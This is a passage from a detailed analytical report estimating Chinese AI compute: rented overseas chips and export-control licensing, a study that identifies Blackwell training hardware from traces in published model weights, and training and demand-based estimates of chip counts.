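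King's lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from journalists' reports of what Chinese companies rent. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that cloud providers had set aside for the big American AI labs left 11 million. King then sorted through a remaining category of smaller Nvidia customers and arrived at about 9 million H100e available for commercial rent.

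To reach the upper bound, Chinese companies would have to rent every one of those chips. King thinks the real figure is around 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. But that assumes journalists have found nearly all the rentals. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and the press had found only about a quarter of chip smuggling. Companies have less reason to hide a lawful rental, but many still keep their contracts confidential, so the true figure is more likely to be some way above 670,000 than below it.

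The most recent estimate is a December 2026 projection by Pilz and Khan for IFP, the think tank whose H200 estimate appeared earlier. They put rented capacity at 670,000 B300e, about a third of all the compute Chinese companies can access. King's lower bound is also 670,000, but in a much smaller unit.

| Estimate | Date | As published | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million H100e | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) |
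| King | May 2026 | 670,000 to about 9 million H100e | 0.67 to 9 million, probably near the bottom |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | 670,000 B300e | about 1.7 million at 8-bit ratings; about 5 million if the B300's rating is 4-bit |

The 8-bit conversion is more plausible. If 670,000 B300e is a third of Chinese access, the total is about 2 million B300e, or 5 million H100e at 8-bit ratings. The 4-bit conversion would make it 15 million H100e, more than five times ChinaTalk's total from April.

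If Pilz and Khan's figure is for 8-bit performance, it is about 65% higher than ChinaTalk's median but still within ChinaTalk's range. Some of the difference could be real growth, since operators were quickly installing Blackwell chips during the eight months between the estimates. Pilz and Khan's figure is also a projection, so it may include chips that were not yet running. The two estimates agree more closely on the share of Chinese compute that is rented, which ChinaTalk puts at 37%.

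Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on the estimate of compute inside China. King says that ChinaTalk's figure would increase China's compute by at least 80%. The increase is 57% when measured against ChinaTalk's own count of about 1.8 million H100e inside China, so King evidently uses a lower domestic estimate.

Outsiders can also infer rentals from demand. In a second article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and again got about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the 1.8 million inside China leaves about a million for rentals. But an error in either number would be a much larger share of this remainder. If the demand estimate were 20% too high, the remainder would fall to about 420,000.

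### Can labs train models on distant chips?

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. If that were right, a million H100e abroad would be much less useful to a lab than a million at home. A reader replied that the delays should not be a barrier, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

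Engineers in Beijing can train a model on chips in Johor without delay being a problem, as long as the whole training run takes place at one site. The chips have to exchange results with each other constantly, but they do this over cables inside the data centre. The engineers only need to send instructions and check on progress. Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message and its reply take at least 45 milliseconds, which an engineer would barely notice.

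Moving the training data isn't much of an obstacle either. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 hours. The data would also fit on a few hard drives, and the finished model is far smaller.

A lab that tried to spread one training run across Johor and Beijing would face serious delays. Chips in one city would repeatedly wait for results from the other, and the connection between the cities would carry far less data than the network inside a cluster. So a lab can't simply treat its rented and domestic chips as a single machine. It can, however, train one model abroad while it runs experiments or serves customers at home.

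Chinese companies also appear to be training models abroad already. The Carnegie Endowment says Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models, and this is better evidence than any general argument about network speed.

Data rules are a more serious constraint, but they mostly affect work that uses Chinese users' data. Pre-training relies largely on web pages, books and code, which a lab can often copy abroad without sending any user's records. Conversations with Chinese users are more sensitive, and a lab may need them to improve a chatbot after pre-training. Serving those users from Malaysia would also mean sending their questions there. A lab could pre-train abroad and do the later stages at home, or use its foreign chips to serve foreign customers. Data rules therefore limit what a lab can do with rented chips, but they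 don't justify leaving those chips out of an estimate of training capacity.

### What licences and reports could reveal

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the computing power involved when it announced its remote access rule in November 2026. King was not aware of any cloud provider that shared figures on Chinese customers with the US government. The licensing process could give officials much better information.

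The contracts that matter most for the estimates far exceed the rule's threshold of about 300 B200s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 50 times that size, and ByteDance's reported Malaysian deal about 120 times. To continue, the providers must apply for licences, and BIS can hardly judge an application without knowing who the customer is and how many chips it would use. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. That could expose arrangements in which one company runs the chips for another, as Speedmatrix reportedly did for Alibaba.

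The separate reports on chips sent to American companies in Malaysia and the other four listed countries will probably reveal less about rentals. According to Morrison Foerster, the party that exports or transfers the chips must file these reports. A server maker can report that it delivered 10,000 chips to an American cloud company in Johor, but it may not know who will rent them.

BIS would still lack a full count of rented chips. Rentals below the threshold or for recommender systems don't need a licence. Some operators may stop serving Chinese customers rather than apply for one, and dishonest operators may conceal their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk favours a "know your customer" rule like the one the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, which would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. If the rule had no size threshold, it would also cover small rentals.

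The public would see very little of this. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can request them, however. BIS could publish totals by country without naming anyone, and even a single total would improve on current estimates.

Outsiders will learn something from the comments on the rule, which BIS posts online. An operator that wants a higher threshold has a reason to describe how much of its business depends on Chinese tenants, but it can mark that information as confidential and leave it out of the public version.

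The Entity List is public, but it names companies only after officials have decided to act against them. BIS added Megaspeed and six related entities on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). The listing had reportedly been stalled for months.

### Early effects on rented capacity

In the first weeks after the rule took effect, most of the reported disruption involved new capacity. Nvidia had reportedly halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro had told customers there they could not ship servers already on order. Banks had also put loans for related projects on hold. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. The former project manager said that up to half of the future capacity under contract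 in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

That is one anonymous source's guess about chips that mostly aren't running yet, so it doesn't justify halving any of the three estimates. But it does give analysts who count planned clusters at full size, as some do with the one in Johor, good reason to lower that part of their totals.

Existing capacity may be at risk too. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve the seven blacklisted entities. On 3 December, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne, a large data-centre company, had dropped Speedmatrix. DayOne acted because of the blacklisting, so its decision doesn't show how operators will treat Chinese tenants that are not on the list. None of these reports identifies a Chinese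 lab that has lost a specific number of chips.

Rhodium Group modelled a scenario in which Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In that scenario, the United States would have twelve times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, instead of six times. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would have half as much compute as they otherwise would. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled middle course is more likely. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so many Chinese tenants could still be using their rented chips lawfully in early December.

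## Identifying training chips from published model weights

Sales figures, smuggling cases and rental contracts rarely connect particular chips to a particular lab. A model's weights can sometimes make that connection, because they may retain traces of the hardware used to train it. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found that traces in the weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. The labs published these weights themselves, so anyone can download the same evidence.

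### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, software gives every weight an initial value from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI models, uses a generator called Philox when it runs on graphics chips, according to *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026). With the same seed and settings, Philox always produces the same numbers.

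The chip generates many of these numbers at once by dividing the work among small parallel tasks called threads. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed. The first number from each thread goes into the first stretch of weights, the second into the next stretch, and so on.

Suppose a tiny chip ran three threads, A, B and C. It would fill the first six weights with A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 and C2. A chip with four threads would have the same lists for A, B and C but would fill the six weights with A1, B1, C1, D1, A2 and B2, so only the first three weights would be the same.

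On real chips the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For a large enough block of weights, PyTorch runs 2,048 threads on each core. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the study's figures:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (standard server version), H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
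| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

An H100 and a B200 with the same seed would therefore generate the same first 270,336 weights in a block, then different ones. In a block of a billion weights, less than 0.03% would match.

Training then changes most of the weights but barely alters some. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and if a token never appears in the training text, its row can stay almost exactly as the generator set it. The other weights keep only a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to the study.

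Other researchers have found that starting values can survive training. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes recovering a seed from a trained network that used a different generator. Weights that received no training signal had only shrunk by a tiny fixed fraction at each of 392 steps, so the shrinkage could be reversed exactly. Each of 833 such weights then gave 24 equations about the generator's internal state. Together with 31 more equations that always hold, these determined all 19,968 bits of that state, and from it the seed.

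Traces can also survive in a model's behaviour. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared models before and after training on about 10 billion tokens and found that each trained model kept biases from its own starting weights. *SeedPrints* uses the same kind of bias to identify a model's seed. These results make DePue's premise more plausible. But DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, over 3,000 times as many, and faint traces might not last through a run that long.

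DePue did not know the seeds the labs had used, so he tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, looking for the one that best reproduced the pattern in each model's weights. Large searches of this kind are practical. To recover the seeds behind AI-generated pictures, *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) tried all 4.3 billion possible seeds of PyTorch's CPU random number generator, which took about 140 minutes per image. At that pace, DePue's search would take about 136 days on one such machine, and much less on many machines or faster ones.

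### Which models match Blackwell

All four labs had earlier models that match Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

| Lab | Latest earlier model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell | Blackwell chips with that layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| | | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
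| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

The six models may come from only five training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs suggests it could be K3 with further post-training.

The dates in the table are release dates, so each lab must have had access to the chips earlier. If the larger V4 model took two to three months to train, as the study assumes, DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips by early 2026 at the latest, and it could have had them much longer.

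The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. This is limited evidence about which chips those companies use, because the method identifies the hardware on which a model's training began. If a lab continued training an older model, started on Hopper, on Blackwell chips, the result would still match Hopper.

Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the Hopper era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot apparently reused an old model and added something to it on newer hardware. Other companies could have done the same without leaving a readable trace of the newer chips. The method also doesn't work on models with unpublished weights, so more than four Chinese labs may be using Blackwell.

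DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in Meituan's LongCat-2.0. This fits Meituan's statement that it used Chinese-made chips but doesn't confirm it. A model whose initial weights were generated on a CPU would also have no trace of an Nvidia chip's core count, even if it was then trained on Nvidia chips.

A Hopper match doesn't identify the exact chip either. The H800, the H200 and the standard server version of the H100 all have 132 cores, so they put the same numbers in the same places. The study lists DeepSeek-V3 as an H800 model based on DeepSeek's own disclosure. The difference matters because a Chinese company could lawfully buy H800s, but not H100s, in the summer of 2023. The method also can't distinguish the B200 from the B300, or the GB200 from the GB300, but this matters less because all four have always needed a licence for export to China.

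### Could the matches be luck?

Trying trillions of combinations will produce some that match quite well by chance. The study therefore compares each match with the best one expected by chance. It measures matches in sigma, the typical size of random variation.

Two unrelated lists of a million numbers, for example, will usually have a correlation within about 0.001 of zero, so one sigma for lists of that length is 0.001. A correlation of 0.05 would look faint on a graph but would be 50 sigma. So even weights that training has changed a great deal can provide strong evidence if there are enough of them.

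Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match among 6 trillion combinations to reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly too high. If random matches follow a normal distribution, the best one would typically be around 7.3 sigma. The probability that any one combination reaches 8 sigma is about 6 in 10 million billion, so a search of 6 trillion combinations would produce an accidental 8-sigma match only about once in 270 attempts.

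The six models' best results are far above that, ranging from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and no individual test in the study falls below 20. Even at 20 sigma, the probability of an accidental match somewhere in the search is around 2 in 10<sup>76</sup>, so if the results are wrong, the cause must be a mistake in the method or some other way of producing the same pattern.

DePue chose the best seed and layout using some of a model's weights, then tested that combination, unchanged, on other weights. Because this second stage tested only one combination, it didn't need to account for trillions of failed attempts, and a much weaker match would still have been convincing.

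The comparison between layouts also matters because a correct seed alone wouldn't identify the chip. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reproduces a chart from the study that plots match strength against the number of cores for three models. The match peaks at 132 cores for DeepSeek-V3, 148 for V4-Flash and 152 for Kimi K3.

### Tests on known models and real chips

Developers had publicly disclosed the hardware used for 24 models, and DePue's method agreed with all 24 disclosures. These models included Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matches the 152-core layout. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of that model's training.

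Twenty-four correct answers out of 24 are good evidence that the method is accurate, though they can't rule out occasional errors. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty. Developers usually disclose the chips that trained a model, while the fingerprint comes from the chips that created its starting weights, so the agreement also suggests that developers normally use the same kind of chip for both. However, labs that disclose their hardware may be unusual in this respect, and a lab with both American and Chinese chips has more reason to move a model between them.

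DePue also ran the generator on physical chips for two of the six models. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that a B300 running standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and that 445 of those were identical in every bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 Kimi K3 rows that had survived training.

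The main search relied on DePue's understanding of how PyTorch distributes numbers among threads, and these tests checked that understanding. If he had been wrong, a real Blackwell chip running the ordinary software should not have reproduced the weights. For the other four models, the evidence is the search and the method's success elsewhere.

### The AMD alternative

Unemployment Labs identified only one other hardware explanation, the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. An operator can configure it to use just 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then fills weights in the same order as a Blackwell chip.

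AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes produce slightly different results for one of the calculations involved, and rows of weights that training left unchanged preserve those differences. DePue found 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which the two companies' chips would produce different results. According to Owen, the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. This settles the choice between Nvidia and AMD for V4-Flash, but the same test was inconclusive for the other five models.

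DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those five, since a lab would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is strong for MiniMax-M3, because there is no obvious reason to choose 148 units. It is a little weaker for the four models with a 152-core layout, because a lab could get 152 by splitting each MI300X, which has 304 processing units, into two equal halves. But the physical test on V4-Flash shows that at least one of these labs had access to Blackwell, and there is no comparable evidence of large AMD clusters. The MI300X is also restricted from export to China, so the export-control question would remain even if the labs had used it.

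### From starting weights to training

Blackwell chips could have created a model's starting weights even if other chips trained it. Moving the weights afterwards would be easy. At two bytes each, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up 3.2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 43 minutes.

A lab could create a model's starting weights on Blackwell chips and then train it on Hopper, but this would add a step for no obvious benefit. Training software ordinarily creates the starting weights on the same chips that will train the model. DeepSeek could more realistically have trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it reportedly used for some of V4's training, but Epoch AI guesses that labs rarely pre-train large models on Chinese chips. The most likely explanation is that Blackwell chips did much of the training of the models that match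 their fingerprint, but the fingerprint can't show how much.

The pattern also can't show how many chips were used. It depends on the number of cores in each chip, and an eight-chip server could leave the same pattern as a cluster of thousands. The study instead estimates cluster sizes from each model's size and training data.

Outsiders also can't tell from the weights where the chips were, because a B200 in Johor, Malaysia, would produce the same starting weights as one in Shenzhen. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips taken apart overseas and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". The matches for V4-Flash and V4-Pro are equally consistent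 with The Information's account and with a rented cluster in Malaysia.

Legality depends largely on which of these is true. All six models came out before the remote access rule of 19 November, so renting the chips from a foreign company would probably have been lawful, whereas moving them into China without a licence would have been smuggling. DePue says the study doesn't establish where the chips were, how the labs got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.

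### Reception and replication

Some of the publicity went further than the study, which describes the fingerprint as supporting "without proving" the inference that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) quotes DePue's own announcement, which claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four labs had built their newest models on Blackwell. PC Format itself called the evidence circumstantial. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called it strong evidence that the labs had used Blackwell for training.

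The finding gave some support to earlier allegations. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, but did not say how the government knew. Jones points out that the official's claim can't count as independent confirmation of the study. The study is more useful as support for the claim, since DePue's evidence doesn't depend on the official's undisclosed source.

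Jones also cautions that, according to PyTorch's documentation, the same seed may give different results on different platforms or software versions, so anyone repeating the tests needs to match the original settings closely. This is a good reason not to read much into a failed match, but it casts much less doubt on a successful one, because an incorrect setting would be extremely unlikely to reproduce hundreds of rows bit for bit.

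DePue has published code and selected rows of weights for five models. One of them is the older DeepSeek-V3, so the package covers at most four of the six Blackwell matches. Running it would confirm his comparisons, but a full replication would require repeating the search on the labs' own files. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the full results by 16 November, and none appears to have followed by early December. Neither Nvidia nor the four labs appears to have published a technical reply.

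The method may become less useful now that labs know about it. They could create starting weights on ordinary processors, where PyTorch uses a different random number generator that isn't affected by the number of cores in an AI chip. They could also overwrite the unused rows before publishing a model, although the fainter traces in the remaining weights might survive. Neither step would hide which chips trained the models already online, since outsiders have copies of those weights.

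## Working back from training runs and usage

A hardware fingerprint can identify the kind of chip behind a model but not how many chips were used. To estimate the number, analysts work out how much arithmetic the training run needed. That depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of text it learned from, and many Chinese labs publish these figures. Analysts can apply similar reasoning to a whole country by estimating how much its companies are training models and running them for users.

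### The formula, tested on DeepSeek-V3

For each token of training text, a model multiplies every weight it uses by some number and adds up the results, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or four more operations. The total is therefore:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are only a small part of the total. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say that using the total for LongCat-2.0 would make the estimate 33 times too high. They also point out that the formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing each token with the ones before it.

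The number of chips is then:

chips ≈ operations ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × running time)

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek's H800 chips calculate as fast as the H100, which has a 16-bit rating of 0.99 petaflops in the hardware tables of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). At 35% utilisation, the run would need 2.63 million chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million for pre-training, 1% more. DeepSeek's cluster would have needed 54 days for the run. By this estimate, finishing in that time would take about 2,030 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

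This is a good check on the "6" in the formula, but it shows little about how well the method works when the hardware is unknown. DeepSeek's figures imply a utilisation of 34.6%, so anyone who assumes 35% and the right number of days will get the right answer. The table shows the results of other assumptions.

| Utilisation | 30-day run | 54-day run | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,400 chips | 3,600 | 2,100 |
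| 35% | 3,700 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 2,600 | 1,400 | 850 |

An estimate of chip-hours is more reliable than an estimate of the number of chips, because it doesn't depend on how long the training run took. Outsiders rarely know the duration, and release dates give only a rough idea of it.

The utilisation figure also has to match the speed rating used. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic at 8 bits, where the H800 is rated at twice its 16-bit speed, so the run achieved only about 17% of the 8-bit rating. An analyst who applied 35% utilisation to that rating would estimate half as many chips as DeepSeek used.

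### A test on Blackwell chips

A South Korean model provides a similar test on newer hardware. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training a model with 33 billion active weights on about 8.2 trillion tokens, using 512 B200s for about 70 days. At 35% of the B200's 16-bit rating of 2.25 petaflops, the formula gives 340 chips, a third too few, because the actual utilisation was about 23%.

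Part of the gap arises because SK Telecom saved memory by having the chips repeat the first pass of calculations instead of storing the results. This adds roughly two operations per weight that don't count as useful work. Counting them would raise utilisation to about 31%. The company also accepted a 5% loss of speed for a component that made training more stable. Outsiders usually can't see such choices in a finished model, so an estimate that assumes 35% utilisation could easily be too low by a third.

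### Estimates for models trained on undisclosed hardware

Unemployment Labs used the formula to estimate the size of the clusters that trained the models that match Blackwell. It assumed 35% utilisation and a training run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
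| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

DeepSeek disclosed the two figures that determine how much arithmetic V4-Pro's training run required, 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens. The run therefore needed about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times as many as V3. If each chip ran at 35% of 2.25 petaflops, that is 3.4 million chip-hours, or 2,400 chips for 60 days and 1,600 for 90. The best estimate from Unemployment Labs is towards the top of this range. At SK Telecom's 23%, the run would need 3,600 chips for 60 days or 2,400 for 90.

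The study's full range for V4-Pro is wide but reasonable. At 35% utilisation, the training run would take 24 days on 6,000 chips or 190 days on 750. A lab in a hurry might use 6,000 chips, while a lab short of chips might have to accept a run of about 190 days.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash has 13 billion active weights and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the simple formula, that training would need 650 to 870 chips over six to eight weeks. The study's best estimate is higher, presumably because it includes work that the formula leaves out.

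Kimi K3's training run is harder to estimate because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used. The best estimate is 2,000 chips for three months or 3,000 for two, which is about 4.3 million chip-hours. With 104 billion active weights, that is enough for around 20 trillion tokens. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion, the amount Meituan reported for LongCat-2.0, which would have required 3,600 to 5,300 Blackwells. Both token counts are guesses, but 20 trillion isn't obviously too low, since Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion.

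All of these estimates also assume that Blackwell chips both created the starting weights and did the training. The numbers would be much larger on Huawei hardware. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a run the size of K3's would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs to finish in 90 days.

### Checking Meituan's 50,000 chips

For LongCat-2.0, the analyst starts with a chip count and checks whether it is believable. Meituan's model uses about 48 billion weights for an average token, so training on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume the chips resemble Huawei's 910B and that utilisation was 30%, the figure Huawei reported for training Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They arrive at 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

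That total includes time lost to failures, restarts and communication delays. If the 910B's 16-bit performance is in the middle of its range of ratings, chips that never stopped would need about 1.1 million accelerator-days. The 1.7 million total therefore implies that the cluster was making progress about two-thirds of the time, within the 40% to 75% that the analysts consider realistic for a large Ascend cluster.

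Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the pre-training total only as "millions of accelerator-days". Taken literally, that means at least two million, or 40 days on 50,000 chips, so the estimate may be slightly low. The check shows that Meituan's account is plausible, but it can't confirm the number of chips, because a cluster of 25,000 could have done the same work in twice the time.

### Why a training run sets only a lower bound

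The formula covers only the computing used in one successful run. It leaves out the smaller models a lab trains beforehand to test designs and data mixtures, as well as large runs that fail. DeepSeek's reported attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips used computing time but produced no published model from which outsiders could estimate it.

Post-training also adds to the compute used. It took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, but newer models need much more elaborate post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then training a single model to imitate all of them. DeepSeek doesn't say how much compute this took, and an estimate based on the 33 trillion pre-training tokens leaves it out.

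The same cluster can run a lab's experiments first and its final run afterwards, so a lab whose final run took a fifth of its development compute doesn't necessarily have five times as many chips as that run used. But V4-Pro and V4-Flash match different kinds of Blackwell chip, so if each model stayed on the kind it started on, DeepSeek used at least two clusters. The best estimates for the two models add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 chips.

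Serving users can take far more chips than training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer from DeepSeek's estimated revenue and published prices that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chat service. They estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran V4-Pro alone. DeepSeek's paid traffic might therefore need anywhere from less than a fifth of that many chips to more than three times as many.

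The safest lower bound for V4-Pro is 750 chips, the bottom of the study's range. It applies only to the time of the run, because a lab that rented its cluster may have given it up since. Unemployment Labs goes well beyond a lower bound when it suggests that the labs have probably spent billions of dollars on export-controlled chips. At the study's price of about $70,000 per chip, the five clusters in the table would cost $460 million to $650 million. The rest would have to be for chips used in experiments, serving and other work, which the formula can't count.

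### Estimating national compute from demand

In an April 2026 article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated China's total compute from what it is used for. His estimate was almost the same as the one Aqib Zakaria had reached by counting chips, published in ChinaTalk a day earlier.

Corvino began with serving, and estimated that China's AI services together keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest item is business use of AI models, at 50,000. OpenAI had reported that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Using those minimums and assuming that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, Corvino calculated that OpenAI's business customers needed at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added an estimate for other American suppliers, based largely on judgement, and put Chinese demand at 40% of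 the American total.

Other items in the estimate are closer to guesses. They include 30,000 H100e for recommendation systems and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses. Corvino has the least confidence in the 45,000 figure. Serving some 300 million casual users, by contrast, takes only about 1,000 H100e.

For training, Corvino multiplied V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours by 1.5, suspecting that Chinese labs understate their compute. Corvino then estimated how many runs of various sizes the country's labs carry out each year, including failed experiments. These runs total 298 million H100e-hours, about 71 times the adjusted V3 figure. That would require 128,000 H100e if training clusters work for four months a year at 80%.

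The formula can't rule out the 1.5 multiplier. If V3 took 50% more GPU-hours, its utilisation would have been 23%, the same as SK Telecom's. However, V3 was a somewhat dated example of a typical run. V4-Pro, released later that month, took about three times as many operations to train.

The last steps convert active chips into a total stock:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Running continuously to serve users | 237,000 |
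| Divided by 55%, because deployed chips are not always busy | 431,000 |
| Plus training clusters | about 558,000 |
| Divided by 20%, the assumed share of all Chinese chips in operation | 2.8 million |

Four-fifths of the final estimate therefore consists of chips that are in transit, in reserve, newly installed or otherwise idle. Corvino considers 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives a total of 5.6 million chips at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. If the utilization of the deployed chips also varies across its stated range of 40% to 70%, the total could be between about 1.6 and 7.2 million.

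That step also seems to count some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but applies it to a figure that already includes idle ones. The training clusters, for example, work for only four months a year, so training keeps about 34,000 H100e busy on average over the year. Adding the 237,000 for serving and dividing by 20% gives only 1.4 million. If every deployed serving chip counts as operating, however lightly loaded, the total is 2.3 million.

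Official usage figures are little help in choosing between estimates, because they are consistent with very different amounts of computing power. China's National Data Administration reported that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, according to Fortune (2026). A reader of ChinaTalk objected that this would imply 7.3 million H100e, which matches Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100e. But that rate may be far too low. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a test in which a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or some 18 million an hour for each H100e. At that speed, 140 trillion tokens a day would need only about 320,000 H100e. The test used favourable settings, though, and the official total may include many tokens processed by small, cheap models.

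### Does the agreement at 2.8 million mean anything?

Zakaria and Corvino worked separately and compared results only after finishing, so neither adjusted an estimate to match the other's. Their estimates agreed, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that they "may be on the right track".

The estimate is weak evidence, mainly because it depends on the assumption that 20% of China's chips are in use. Assuming 15% would have given 3.7 million, and 25% would have given 2.2 million. All three are within the range that Corvino considers plausible. The 20% comes from conversations and common opinion in the field, and it is hard to see how anyone could know the share in use without first having an idea of how many chips there are. If that idea came from earlier chip counts, the two methods are less independent than they look.

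The two estimates may not measure the same thing. Zakaria's includes about a million H100e rented abroad. Corvino's last step is meant to find every chip China has bought, including those still in boxes but not rented ones. On that reading, Corvino's estimate should be compared with the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counted inside China, and the two no longer agree.

The units are also a problem. Corvino converts tokens into H100e at a single rate, while Zakaria counts each chip by its rated arithmetic speed, which understates what H20s can do for users. A country with many H20s could therefore meet much more demand than its H100e total suggests.

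ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later described the two methods as converging on "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". Neither method supports a range nearly that narrow. The demand estimate is useful mostly as a check on the order of magnitude. It would be surprising if China had 300,000 or 30 million H100e, but not if it had 1.5 million or 5 million.

### The supply-side range

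The count of chips has a better-founded range, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, but ChinaTalk's description of it as a 90% range is doubtful. Its ends match the sums of the ends for each component:

| Component | Low | Median | High |
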